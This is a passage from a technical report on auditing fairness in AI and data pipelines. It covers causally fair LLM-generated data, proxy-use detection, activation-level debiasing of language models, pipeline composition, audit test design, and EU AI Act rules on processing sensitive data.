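The experiments used four open models, the same three surveys and a synthetic population with known equations. Okanović and colleagues first tested, without removing anything, how closely the generated stories matched the gaps in the reference data. They compared their method with three kinds of prompting: asking only for the story (plain), also asking the model to reason first (chain-of-thought), and adding estimated probabilities for each requested attribute (retrieval). The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in the total gap between groups for the final outcomes.

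| Language model | Plain | Chain of thought | Retrieval | Causally fair generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.25 | 7.62 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4.14 | 8.92 | 12.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.06 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 8.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 0.66 |

The last two models are from 2026, so newer models still get these gaps wrong when they choose the attributes themselves.

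This test put retrieval at a disadvantage because the request supplied no facts about the person, so the retrieved probabilities described the whole population rather than differences between groups. A second test, on two of the datasets, was fairer to retrieval because it supplied race or sex along with the background variables. Retrieval's average error was still 9.2 points, the same as plain prompting, compared with 1.6 for causally fair generation. Giving a language model the right probabilities evidently does not make it choose answers at those rates.

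The results in the last column are similar across models largely because the system chooses the values and the models only write them into the stories. When a separate model extracted the values from the stories, they matched the chosen ones at least 98.7% of the time.

The next table shows the average size of each influence before and after its removal, in percentage points. The middle columns cover the final outcomes in all four datasets, with no paths permitted. The last two cover salary in the synthetic population, with paths through education permitted.

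| Influence removed | Before | After | Before, education permitted | After, education permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.82 | 1.32 | 6.65 | 2.25 |
| Indirect | 2.62 | 0.97 | 6.96 | 7.26 |
| Spurious | 2.98 | 0.08 | 4.34 | 0.05 |
| All three (total gap) | 6.56 | 0.54 | 9.27 | 4.15 |

When no paths were permitted, the method removed most of each influence. It also worked on requests that ran against causal order, reducing the total employment gap in the synthetic population from 8.44 points to 0.97.

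The results with education permitted are harder to judge. The direct influence of sex on salary does not pass through education, so it should have fallen to zero, but a third of it remained. The indirect influence should have fallen somewhat, because sex also affects salary through employment alone and that path was forbidden, but it rose slightly. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that these totals cannot separate permitted influence from forbidden influence that the method failed to remove. They know the synthetic population's equations, so they could have calculated the permitted part exactly and compared it with the result. Each experiment also used only one round of generation, so the confidence intervals leave out variation between rounds.

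The method needs a credible causal diagram and representative data on the relevant population, which may not exist. Okanović and colleagues tested whether language models could propose the diagram from the variables' names. They used 12 cases and listed the names in five different orders for each. ChatGPT 6 Astra matched the reference diagram 85% of the time, and the best open model matched it 60% of the time.

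Some of the mismatches were reasonable alternatives. In a content-moderation case, the protected attribute was an author's primary language, and Astra usually treated the content of the message as unaffected by language. That makes sense if "content" means what the author intended to say, but not if it means what the author wrote. The choice determines whether the method counts a difference that arises through content as an effect of language and removes it. Okanović and colleagues therefore want a user or an expert to review each proposed diagram.

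They also caution that the stories may still contain stereotypes. Their tests measured only the listed attributes, but a story includes other details, and the language model still determines how those depend on the listed attributes. In one published example, the system chose a woman aged 60 to 74 with some college education, a part-time job and a salary below $25,000. The language model named her Martha, made her a library assistant and gave her a love of gardening. One story cannot show bias, but if the model gives women and men with otherwise identical records different occupations, sex is again influencing the output through occupation, an unlisted attribute.

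## Finding intermediate computations that stand in for the attribute

An auditor who has a system's code can search it for values, such as a generated occupation, that stand in for a protected attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest. They flag the intermediate computation if its result is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the program's output.

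### Association and influence

Suppose a program computes an intermediate value M = p₁(x) from a person's record x, then an output p₂(x, M). The association between M and the protected attribute A is

1 − [H(M | A) + H(A | M)] / H(M, A).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 1 if M and A each determine the other, and 0 if they are independent. It measures how well each predicts the other because a large set of inputs together predicts almost any attribute, so a one-way measure would flag nearly every model.

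The influence of M is the chance that one person's output changes when M takes the value computed for another person, with both people drawn at random:

P[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))].

The program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate value has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that uses small decision trees to decide on home loans. Their example has four zip codes of equal size. Everyone in w1 and w2 is white, everyone in b1 and b2 is Black, and half the residents of each zip code have a high interest in a loan. The table compares three trees.

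| The bank offers a loan to | Condition tested | Association of condition with race | Influence of condition | Association of offers with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of w1 and w2 | Lives in w1 or w2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Residents of w1 and b1 | Lives in w1 or b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Residents of w1 and w2 with high interest, and of b1 and b2 with low interest | Lives in w1 or w2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

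The influence is 0.5 in each case because a second, randomly chosen person has a different value of the condition half the time, and this difference always changes the decision.

In the third tree, half of each racial group gets an offer, so an audit of the offers alone would find no racial disparity. But the intermediate computation shows that every white applicant who is keen on a loan gets an offer, while every Black applicant who is keen on one is refused.

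Real proxies are less exact, and the association measure drops quickly as the match worsens. If 10% of the people in each zip code belonged to the other group, the condition in the third tree would still match race 90% of the time, but its association would be only 0.36.

### Why the code matters

It would be simpler to define proxy use by a program's inputs and outputs, however someone wrote the code. Datta and colleagues show that no such definition can meet four reasonable requirements:

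- A model that is influenced by A itself has proxy use.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs does not remove proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of A has no proxy use.

The proof appears in a companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017). Let A and X be independent coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ. A model that outputs 1 when Y and A differ uses A explicitly, so it has proxy use. If the model instead computes Y from X and A internally, the two uses of A cancel and the output is always X, which is independent of A. The second requirement implies that this model still has proxy use, but the fourth implies that it has none.

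Datta and colleagues therefore judge a program as written. The drawback is that they can judge two programs with identical outputs differently, and a developer can hide a proxy by rewriting the code. They assume that the developer cooperates.

### Search, judgement and repair

The full procedure has five steps:

1. List the program's sub-expressions, such as conditions and subtrees. In a sum, any group of terms counts.
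2. Calculate the association and influence of each one, using data that include the protected attribute.
3. Show a person every sub-expression that exceeds both thresholds.
4. If the person rejects one, try replacing it, or an expression inside it or in the branches it controls, with a constant. Keep the replacement that costs the least accuracy while bringing association or influence below its threshold.
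5. Repeat until no rejected proxy remains.

The search covers every decomposition the definition allows, though in logistic regression their number grows exponentially with the size of the model. The repairs eventually end because each one shrinks the program. In the third loan tree, a strict threshold would force the repair to replace the zip-code condition itself. The bank would then offer loans either to everyone with high interest or to everyone with low interest, and either rule would reverse half of its original decisions.

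Step 3 is necessary because a proxy can have a legitimate use. Datta and colleagues made these judgements themselves in their case studies.

| Model predicts | Protected attribute | Flagged computation | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable, because study time is relevant to grades |
| Having a credit card | Health | Income of 33,315 or less | Justifiable |
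| Having a student loan | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
| Contraceptive use in Indonesia | Religion | Low education | Possibly concerning |
| Credit approval in Japan | Gender | Joblessness | Possibly excusable as a business necessity |

The person judges only what the search flags, so human judgement cannot correct a missed proxy.

A repair can reduce a proxy's influence without removing the proxy. In a tree that predicted income from the Adult census data without using gender, the first condition was relationship status, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that condition and replaced an education condition further down, which reduced both the influence of relationship status and the whole tree's association with gender.

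To measure how much repair changes a model's predictions, Datta and colleagues inserted a model predicting students' alcohol use at random places in a model predicting their grades. The search found the inserted model every time. After repair, agreement with the original model fell roughly in proportion to the inserted proxy's influence.

Parts of a program can also be more closely associated with an attribute than the whole program is. In the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a fire department's promotion rule had an association with minority status of 0.044 overall, but 0.051 in its branch for lieutenants and 0.060 in its branch for captains. The differences are small and the dataset has only 118 people, but the results fit the facts of the dispute, in which no minority candidate was eligible for promotion to lieutenant.

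### Proxies made by combining inputs

An auditor who tests each input separately can miss a proxy. For example, two towns of equal size might each have a North School and a South School, and half the children in each town might belong to a religious minority. In the first town, all the minority children attend North School and the other children attend South School. In the second town, it is the other way round.

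An applicant's town doesn't help predict their religion, because half of each town belongs to the minority. Knowing whether they went to a North School or a South School doesn't help either, because half the pupils at each kind of school belong to the minority. But town and school together predict religion exactly. A decision tree that branches on town and then on school can therefore reconstruct religion, so testing the whole subtree gives an association of 1 even though each input alone has an association of 0.

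Removing an input that acts as a proxy can also lead the training algorithm to build a new proxy by combining other inputs. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues treated marital status as protected, found that relationship status was a proxy for it, removed relationship status and retrained the tree. The new tree contained a different proxy made from age, sex and capital losses. Its association and influence were each about 0.1.

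Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the test to weighted sums. In their version, an intermediate computation can include any fraction of each term, from none to all. Association is its squared correlation with A, and influence is its variance divided by the variance of the prediction. Influence can exceed 1 because terms in the full prediction may cancel. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

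One test used a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The protected attribute was the difference between a community's percentages of Black and white residents. The single input most closely associated with this attribute had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another combination had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so the other inputs cancelled most of its variation.

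This linear version would miss the two schools. Town and school are each uncorrelated with religion, so every weighted sum of them is too.

### The test on the hiring model

The hiring model is linear, so the measures of Yeom and colleagues apply directly. As before, each version's estimate of experience is also its prediction of performance.

| Version | Computation tested | Association with A | Influence | Effect of A on the prediction |
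|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Z | Z | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (c) 1.2Z + 0.6V | The whole estimate | 0.53 | 1 | 0.6 |
| | 0.6V | 0.67 | 0.20 | |
| | 0.2Z + 0.6V | 0.70 | 0.26 | |
| (e) W − 1.5A | The whole estimate | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| | −1.5A | 1 | 1.8 | |

The test works best on version (c). Its strongest proxy is 0.2Z + 0.6V, which is the estimate of religion that training had added to the formula. Neither exam results nor neighbourhood alone is as closely associated with religion.

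Version (a) also fails, although religion has no effect on it, because family background links exam results to religion. Yeom and colleagues handle such cases by letting the user exempt one input as justified. A proxy is then exempt if it is no longer a proxy without that input and is not much more closely associated with A than the input is. If the employer exempts exam results, version (a) passes and version (c) still fails because of neighbourhood. But version (b), 1.5Z, also passes, because multiplying a formula by 1.5 changes neither measure. The test therefore cannot detect the extra weight given to exam results as a guess at religion.

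Whether version (e) passes the audit depends on how much of the code the auditor has. If a supplier delivers the estimates as a finished column, they pass, even though religion affects them. An auditor who has the supplier's formula would find the term −1.5A and flag it. The same auditor would also flag version (d), W − A, even though religion has no effect on it.

The criterion tests whether the intermediate value is associated with A, whatever the cause, and whether changing that value changes the program's output. Only the second test is causal, so the criterion does not measure the effect of A. The use of association is deliberate, because it spares the auditor from drawing a causal diagram of the world, and Yeom and colleagues regard any association with the attribute as suspect. But a flag is then only a reason to investigate, and a pass on a finished column does not rule out an effect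 of A. The auditor can detect that effect only by changing A and recomputing the whole system.

### Hidden layers of language models

A neural network also computes intermediate values, but Datta and colleagues left large networks to future work because, written in their programming language, a large network would be an enormous program. Later studies examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. These studies provide two kinds of evidence, one for each half of the proxy-use test.

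Probing means training a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the attribute, but the rest of the network may not use it. To show that the network uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

The same distinction applies when a language model writes out its reasoning before answering. If the reasoning includes a guess at an applicant's race, that guess is available to the model, but the answer may not depend on it. An auditor can test this by editing the guess and having the model continue from that point.

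Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, probed three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their classifiers were roughly 75% accurate at identifying which of four racial or ethnic groups a text was about. They then showed the models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's race through language or country, and asked for the patient's race. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

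Hu and colleagues corrected about 80% of the Llama errors they targeted by reversing and amplifying the activations of neurons associated with explicit words for the wrongly chosen race. Neurons associated with indirect cues, such as the names of Asian countries, had been more active, but changing them had less effect, so strong activation was a poor indicator of how much the model relied on a neuron. These experiments show that the neurons help produce the name of a race, but they do not test whether the neurons affect a decision such as a diagnosis.

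Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested decisions by giving two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, profiles of fictional applicants to universities and jobs. The profiles included names that suggested a race but did not state it. The models answered only "Yes" or "No".

The researchers looked for a part of the models' activations, called a subspace, that represented an applicant's race. They trained the search on pairs of applicants so that copying the subspace's values from one applicant to the other would produce the same decision as changing the second applicant's name to the first's. On new, balanced pairs, copying the best subspace in Gemma produced that decision 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring. This is evidence that Gemma used the information in the subspace, because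 changing the internal values changed the decision while the written profile stayed the same. The result also shows that an auditor cannot rely on written reasoning alone, since these models wrote none.

The next table shows Gemma's admission rates after several changes to the same layer. The bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions when the same qualifications appear with names from each of the four groups, averaged over profiles. It ranges from 0 to 50.

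| Change to the activations | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 50% | 52% | 62% | 13.5 |
| Race subspace set to its average | 60% | 63% | 62% | 58% | 5.8 |
| Race subspace removed | 61% | 64% | 65% | 62% | 2.6 |
| Whole layer set to its average | 57% | 48% | 53% | 61% | 11.9 |
| Random subspace of the same size removed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

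Averaging the race subspace cut the bias score by more than half, and Black applicants went from the lowest admission rate to the highest. The fourth row is puzzling because averaging the whole layer barely reduced the bias, even though it also averages the race subspace. The subspace takes up 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, so it may well carry information besides race.

In Gemma, the subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, averaging the subspace made Gemma reject nearly everyone. In Llama, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring. Nguyen and Tan chose prompts on which the models showed bias, so the results do not measure how common such bias is.

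*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a correction that transferred better. When the researchers added realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, leading models of the time showed racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. The researchers identified directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender in a simple synthetic dataset, then neutralised them while the models assessed candidates. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. Since the correction changed decisions, the models were using something that lay along those directions.

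The hidden value can also be a judgement about the person that varies with the attribute. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared a model's activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for statements by beginners. They took the difference as a direction for expertise and scored users by how far the model's activations lay along it. They tested three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions from 20 occupations.

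Scores shifted when users mentioned their race, gender or income. For example, Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to users who said they were White or Black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. But the evidence on race and gender is uncertain, because the caption to the main results reports no significant differences for either.

In a separate hiring task with 111 résumés, pushing Gemma 2 2B's activations along the expertise direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 25%. But without this intervention, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups in any of the three models.

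Fuentes and Mueller conclude that audits of behaviour can miss biases inside a model. Their experiment shows that pushing far enough along the expertise direction can change decisions, but the ordinary differences between groups may be too small to do so. An experiment closer to the proxy-use test would replace each candidate's expertise score with that of an otherwise identical candidate from another group, then count how many decisions changed.

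## Testing the whole pipeline

An auditor cannot reliably approve a pipeline just because every stage passes a separate test. Testing the stages separately would be convenient, because different teams or companies often build them.

### Why fair stages can make an unfair whole

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, treat hiring as two decisions, first whom to interview and then which interviewees to hire. They start from equal opportunity, a criterion that requires qualified people to have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their group. If both stages meet this criterion for people who would do the job well, so does the whole process, because the chance of being hired is the chance of being interviewed multiplied by the chance of being hired once interviewed.

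But the first stage often judges a different quality. A recruiter choosing whom to interview may see only CVs, and some people who would do the job well have weak CVs because nobody advised them on how to write one.

Suppose two groups each include 100 people who would do a job well. Of these, 90 in the majority group and 60 in the minority group have good CVs. The employer interviews everyone with a good CV and nobody else, then hires half of the suitable interviewees from each group. People with good CVs have the same chance of an interview in both groups, and suitable interviewees have the same chance of being hired, so each stage passes when tested separately. Yet the employer hires 45 of the 100 suitable people in the majority group and only 30 of the 100 in the minority group.

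The second stage may be unable to correct unfairness introduced in the first. Bower and colleagues point out that if only one or two minority candidates get an interview, the employer cannot hire more than that number of them.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that two stages are enough to produce unfairness of any size. Suppose a company sorts similar candidates into teams and hires one team at random. It later promotes everyone it hired if they were the first team, and nobody otherwise. All candidates had the same chance of a job, and members of the hired team are treated the same. But anyone hired from the first team is certain to be promoted, while equally good candidates on the other teams had no chance of promotion even if hired.

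Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show that components that look unfair can also form a fair system. They conclude that testing components individually cannot reliably establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair. For example, version (d) of the hiring pipeline, W − A, gives applicants with the same experience different estimates if their religions differ, but religion has no overall effect on the result.

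These chains mostly select people, so each stage evaluates only those who passed the previous one. The hiring pipeline instead builds features, and every applicant reaches the final formula. The proofs therefore do not apply directly to the hiring pipeline, but the same problem arises there. In version (c), neither formula uses religion, and an auditor can detect its influence only by analyzing both formulas together with the process that produced the data on the application form.

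### What ordinary data preparation does

Even routine data preparation steps can change how a system treats different groups. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) examined 69 such steps in 37 pipelines collected for five public datasets. For each step, they trained the pipeline with and without it and compared the two sets of predictions for the same people. Their main score is the change in one group's rate of favourable predictions minus the change in the other's. They ran each comparison ten times.

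Researchers tested one pipeline that predicts credit risk with and without a step that selects the six highest-scoring features. The step changed the prediction from good risk to bad for 1.1% of the women and 3.6% of the men, so it favoured women.

Several patterns appeared across the pipelines:

| Preparation step | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleting rows with missing values | Introduced bias in two pipelines for Titanic passengers, where 20% of rows had a gap |
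| Creating new features | Often introduced bias, but some new features were harmless |
| Keeping only the best-scoring features | Often increased unfairness |
| Adding or removing rows to balance the outcomes | Had the largest effects, and increased bias in three of four datasets |
| Rescaling numbers | Usually made little difference |

The second row is closest to the hiring pipeline. One Titanic pipeline extracted a title, such as "Mr" or "Mrs", from each passenger's name to capture social status. Most titles also indicate a person's sex, and this step created a large gap between men and women in predicted survival.

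These results are not enough to classify individual steps as safe or unsafe. The same rescaling method favoured opposite groups in two credit pipelines that used different classifiers. Biswas and Rajan found that filling in missing values was fairer than deleting the affected rows, whereas Fernando and colleagues had found the reverse overall in their six datasets. The Titanic and credit datasets are also small, with 891 and 1,000 records, and their scores varied noticeably between runs.

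The score also can't identify what caused a gap between groups, because it measures only the gap. The subtraction step in version (e) would get an excellent score because it reduces the association between experience and religion from 1.5 to 0, but it leaves an effect of −0.5.

Biswas and Rajan also suggest offsetting a biased step with a later one biased in the opposite direction. In their credit example, this reduced the overall gap. But both biases remain, and changing the classifier could upset the balance between them.

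They report that the scores for individual steps mostly follow the same trend as the change in the whole pipeline's fairness. For a pipeline with a single preparation step, this must be true on their main score, because both figures are the gap with the step minus the gap without it. With several steps it is an empirical finding, since removing one step changes the next step's input.

The later paper *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) presents FairPrep, a framework for comparing data preparation methods designed to improve fairness. The paper finds that these methods differ in how they change both the data and the resulting predictions. It does not repeat the earlier measurements of ordinary preparation steps, and it covers only yes-or-no predictions and gaps between groups.

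### Four ways to test an output

To find out whether a protected attribute influences a pipeline's output, an auditor can run four different tests:

- **Association test:** measure the slope of the output on A in the data.
- **Final-model test:** change A in the inputs to the final model, and hold all its other inputs fixed, including generated variables.
- **Code test:** change A wherever the pipeline's code uses it and rerun every stage, but hold the other recorded data fixed.
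- **Full test:** set A by intervention, recompute every recorded variable that A affects, then rerun every stage of the pipeline.

Only the full test measures what this report calls the effect of A. The table gives the results for four hiring pipelines, per unit of religion. In the first three, the final formula returns Ŵ, the estimate of experience.

| Pipeline | Association | Final model | Code | Full |
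|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) Ŵ = 1.2Z + 0.6V | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (d) Ŵ = W − A | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (e) Ŵ = W − 1.5A | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Interview: Ŷ = Z + Q, with Q as recorded | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The association and full columns bring together results from earlier sections and can be calculated from each pipeline's weights and the figures for its recorded variables. Per unit of religion, the association is 0.5 for exam results, 1 for neighbourhood, and 1.5 for experience and the interview score. Religion's effect is 0 on exam results and 1 on each of the other three.

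The final-model column contains only zeros because none of the final formulas takes religion as an input. In the code column, version (c) and the interview pipeline also have zeros because religion appears nowhere in their code. Versions (d) and (e) subtract religion directly, so with recorded experience held fixed, their outputs fall by 1 and 1.5.

The code test and the full test give different results for the applicant with A = 1 and W = 4. Version (d) gives this person an estimate of 3. The code test sets A to 0 but keeps W at 4, so the estimate rises to 4. The full test also lowers W to 3, the value it would have had if the applicant's religion had been different, and the estimate stays at 3.

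### The faults that each test misses

Automated fairness testing usually relies on the final-model test, which misses every fault in the table. According to *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025), the testing programs generate pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute and search for pairs that get different predictions from the trained model. As with the law-school models, any model that leaves the attribute out will pass.

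Du and Chen propose letting the two records also differ in the one feature that the attribute affects most strongly, according to a causal diagram learned from the data. They tested this with eight datasets, four kinds of model, six existing test generators and three fairness measures. With this change, the generators found more discriminatory pairs in 1,209 of 1,296 cases.

Part of this gain probably comes from the looser definition, because records that differ in two features are more likely to get different predictions. In 64% of cases, choosing the extra feature causally did significantly better than choosing it by correlation, which is a more informative comparison.

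For version (c), the method could expose the fault by varying neighbourhood along with religion. But it picks the second record's neighbourhood at random instead of calculating where the applicant would have lived with a different religion. It can therefore show that a pipeline responds to neighbourhood, but not how much of that response is due to religion.

The association test misses version (e), in which two influences cancel. It also flags versions (a) and (d), which is a false alarm unless the auditor objects to associations that come from shared causes.

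The code test misses religion's influence in version (c) and the interview pipeline, because that influence comes through recorded data. It also gives misleading results for the pipelines that do use religion. It gives a strong influence of −1 in version (d), where the subtraction works as intended, and an effect three times the size of the real one in version (e).

In a linear model, the differences between the tests show where the association comes from. The code result minus the final-model result is the part that enters through earlier stages of the code. The full result minus the code result is the part that enters through recorded data, and the total association minus the full result is the part due to shared causes.

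| Pipeline | Final model | Earlier code | Recorded data | Shared causes | Total association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (d) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (e) | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interview | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As the row for version (e) shows, a pipeline can pass an audit of its outputs and still be unfair, because the subtraction cancels the part due to shared causes as well as the effect of religion on experience.

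The full test has gaps of its own:

- It gives 0 for both version (a) and version (b), so the auditor also needs to compare the weights with and without religion.
- A total of zero can hide forbidden paths that cancel, as in the red-car example, so the auditor has to calculate the effect along each path as well.
- An average of zero can hide an effect that changes sign, as with the formula Z + A², so the auditor should test several starting values of A.
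- A total also mixes forbidden influence with permitted influence. If the employer may use real experience, the effect of 1 in the interview pipeline is not a fault.

### An order for the audit

The tests are more useful in a fixed order, because each step tells the auditor where to look next.

1. List every generated variable, with its inputs, its formula or model, and the data that trained it. Include imputed values, scores from other models and embeddings.
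2. Join the code diagram to the world diagram, and keep each real variable alongside its generated version.
3. Mark the forbidden and permitted paths, and record who made each decision and why. Do this before running any tests, so that the results cannot influence what counts as permitted.
4. Run the four tests on each generated variable, starting with those closest to the recorded data. A search for intermediate proxies can add candidates that nobody listed.
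5. Run the four tests on the final output, then calculate the effect along each forbidden path.
6. Repeat the audit whenever anyone retrains or replaces a stage.

In the interview pipeline, step 1 produces two generated variables, estimated experience and the prediction. Estimated experience uses exam results, and the prediction uses estimated experience and the recorded interview score. Step 2 reveals the path from religion through real experience and the interview score to the prediction. In step 3, the employer forbids the arrow from religion to experience, which forbids the whole path.

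In step 4, estimated experience has an association of 0.5 and gets 0 on the other three tests, so the employer's correction has worked up to that point. In step 5, the prediction has an effect of 1. The fault must therefore enter between these steps, where the only new input is the interview score. Testing only the output would have revealed the effect but not where it enters. For a language model that generates several attributes in turn, the auditor can locate a fault by replacing the model's equations one at a time.

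Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan give another reason for looking inside the pipeline. Suppose a company considers two similar candidates, Alice and Bob, but never hires both, and each has a 10% chance of getting the job. A rule limits the difference in their overall chances of being hired and then promoted to 5 percentage points. Their chances of promotion once hired could differ by 50 points within this limit, because 10% of 50 is 5. Bob would see the difference as soon as he compared his offer with Alice's.

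Step 6 matters because retraining the final formula can undo a correction, as it did in version (d). The table shows the results of the four tests for that version before retraining, after retraining with neighbourhood as an extra input, and after retraining with religion as the extra input instead.

| Final formula | Association | Final model | Code | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ŵ (not retrained) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
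| 1.125Ŵ + 0.625V | 1.19 | 0 | −1.125 | 0.625 |
| Ŵ + A | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The code test gives a perfect result in the last row because the two uses of religion cancel, leaving only recorded experience. Recorded experience carries the full effect of religion.

Repeating every test takes a lot of work, so Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan look for first stages that stay fair under any later scoring rule from a specified family. A company could then change its pay policy within that family without auditing its hiring again. Their constructions apply to selecting groups of people. A similar guarantee for generated features would have to limit what the final model can learn from its other inputs.

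### What access the auditor needs

Each test needs different access:

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Association | Outputs for a representative sample of people, with each person's A |
| Final model | The ability to run the final model on chosen inputs |
| Code | The ability to run every stage, including those from outside suppliers |
| Full | Everything for the code test, plus a causal diagram and equations for the recorded variables that A affects |

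To specify the equations, the auditor normally has to estimate how A affects the recorded variables, which requires data on A even if the pipeline never uses it. Organisations often avoid collecting this data, and the law may restrict its use.

EU law gives organisations limited permission to use data on some protected attributes to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, adding Article 4a on "special categories" of personal data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act takes this term from EU data protection law. The categories include race, religion, political opinions and health, but not sex or age. The Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends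 the permission to organisations that deploy those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Organisations using the data must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also secure and pseudonymise the data, limit its reuse, keep it from other parties, document why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the strict-necessity limit to stay, according to the National Law Review. The permission already applies, although the main duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027 or August 2028.

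These conditions affect the four tests differently. An auditor can run the final-model and code tests on invented records, because these tests examine only how the formulas respond. The association test needs real people's attributes, and so does estimating the equations for the full test. Read literally, the condition about other parties prevents a company from giving the data to an outside auditor, so the company would have to run the auditor's tests itself. The deletion rule may also force a company to collect the data again when it repeats the audit after retraining.

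The same regulation revised a rule that could help with access to code. Once the high-risk duties apply, a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. The rule helps the provider run the code test on a supplier's stage, but it does not give outside auditors a right to that access.

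### Reporting results under several diagrams

Even with full access to the code and unlimited data, the auditor could not tell which causal diagram is right. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain that data alone usually narrow the options to a set of diagrams that all imply the same patterns of independence. They sort the other variables into three groups: those that descend from A in every diagram in the set, in none, or in only some.

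The hiring data show which pairs of variables have a direct link, such as religion and neighbourhood, but they do not determine the direction of any of these links. Exam results, neighbourhood, experience and performance all fall into the uncertain group.

The auditor can settle most of this from background knowledge. Religion and exam results come before work experience, which comes before performance in the new job. The auditor may also be willing to assume that religion affects where people live, and not the other way round. That leaves the link between religion and exam results to settle.

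Zuo and colleagues prove that if the attribute has no causes in the diagram, an auditor can identify its descendants as well as someone who knows the whole diagram. Assuming that the attribute has no causes is reasonable for some attributes, but in the hiring model family background affects religion. An auditor who made the assumption there would wrongly conclude that religion affects exam results. Zuo and colleagues also exclude hidden common causes and selected samples, because the usual methods for learning diagrams do not work well with them.

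A report is more honest if it gives the result for each plausible diagram. Let t be the effect of religion on exam results. The two worlds compared earlier give the extreme values of t, which are 0 if family background explains the whole link and 0.5 if religion does. Values in between fit the recorded data equally well.

| Pipeline | Effect of A in general | If t = 0 | If t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
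| (c) | 0.6 + 1.2t | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (d) | t | 0 | 0.5 |
| (e) | t − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Interview | 1 + 2t | 1 | 2 |

The auditor can say with some confidence that religion affects version (c) and the interview pipeline, because the effect is well above zero across the whole range of t. The verdicts on versions (d) and (e) depend on t, and the auditor should report this instead of choosing the diagram that gives a clean result. The other three tests do not depend on t, so the auditor can report them once.

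In the last column, every effect equals the association from the earlier table, because religion's effect on the outputs is the only reason the two are associated there. So when an attribute is as good as randomly assigned, the simple association test gives the same result as the full test.

The report should also list who drew each diagram, which arrows they disagreed about, and how much the results vary between training runs, since this variation can be large in small datasets. It should present the effects as averages, because claims about a single applicant require further assumptions, such as preserved ranks, that no experiment can confirm.

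Better data can sometimes narrow the range. If the employer recorded family background for a sample of applicants, it could regress exam results on both religion and family background. If family background is the only shared cause, the coefficient on religion is t, and the employer would know whether version (d) or version (e) makes the right correction.
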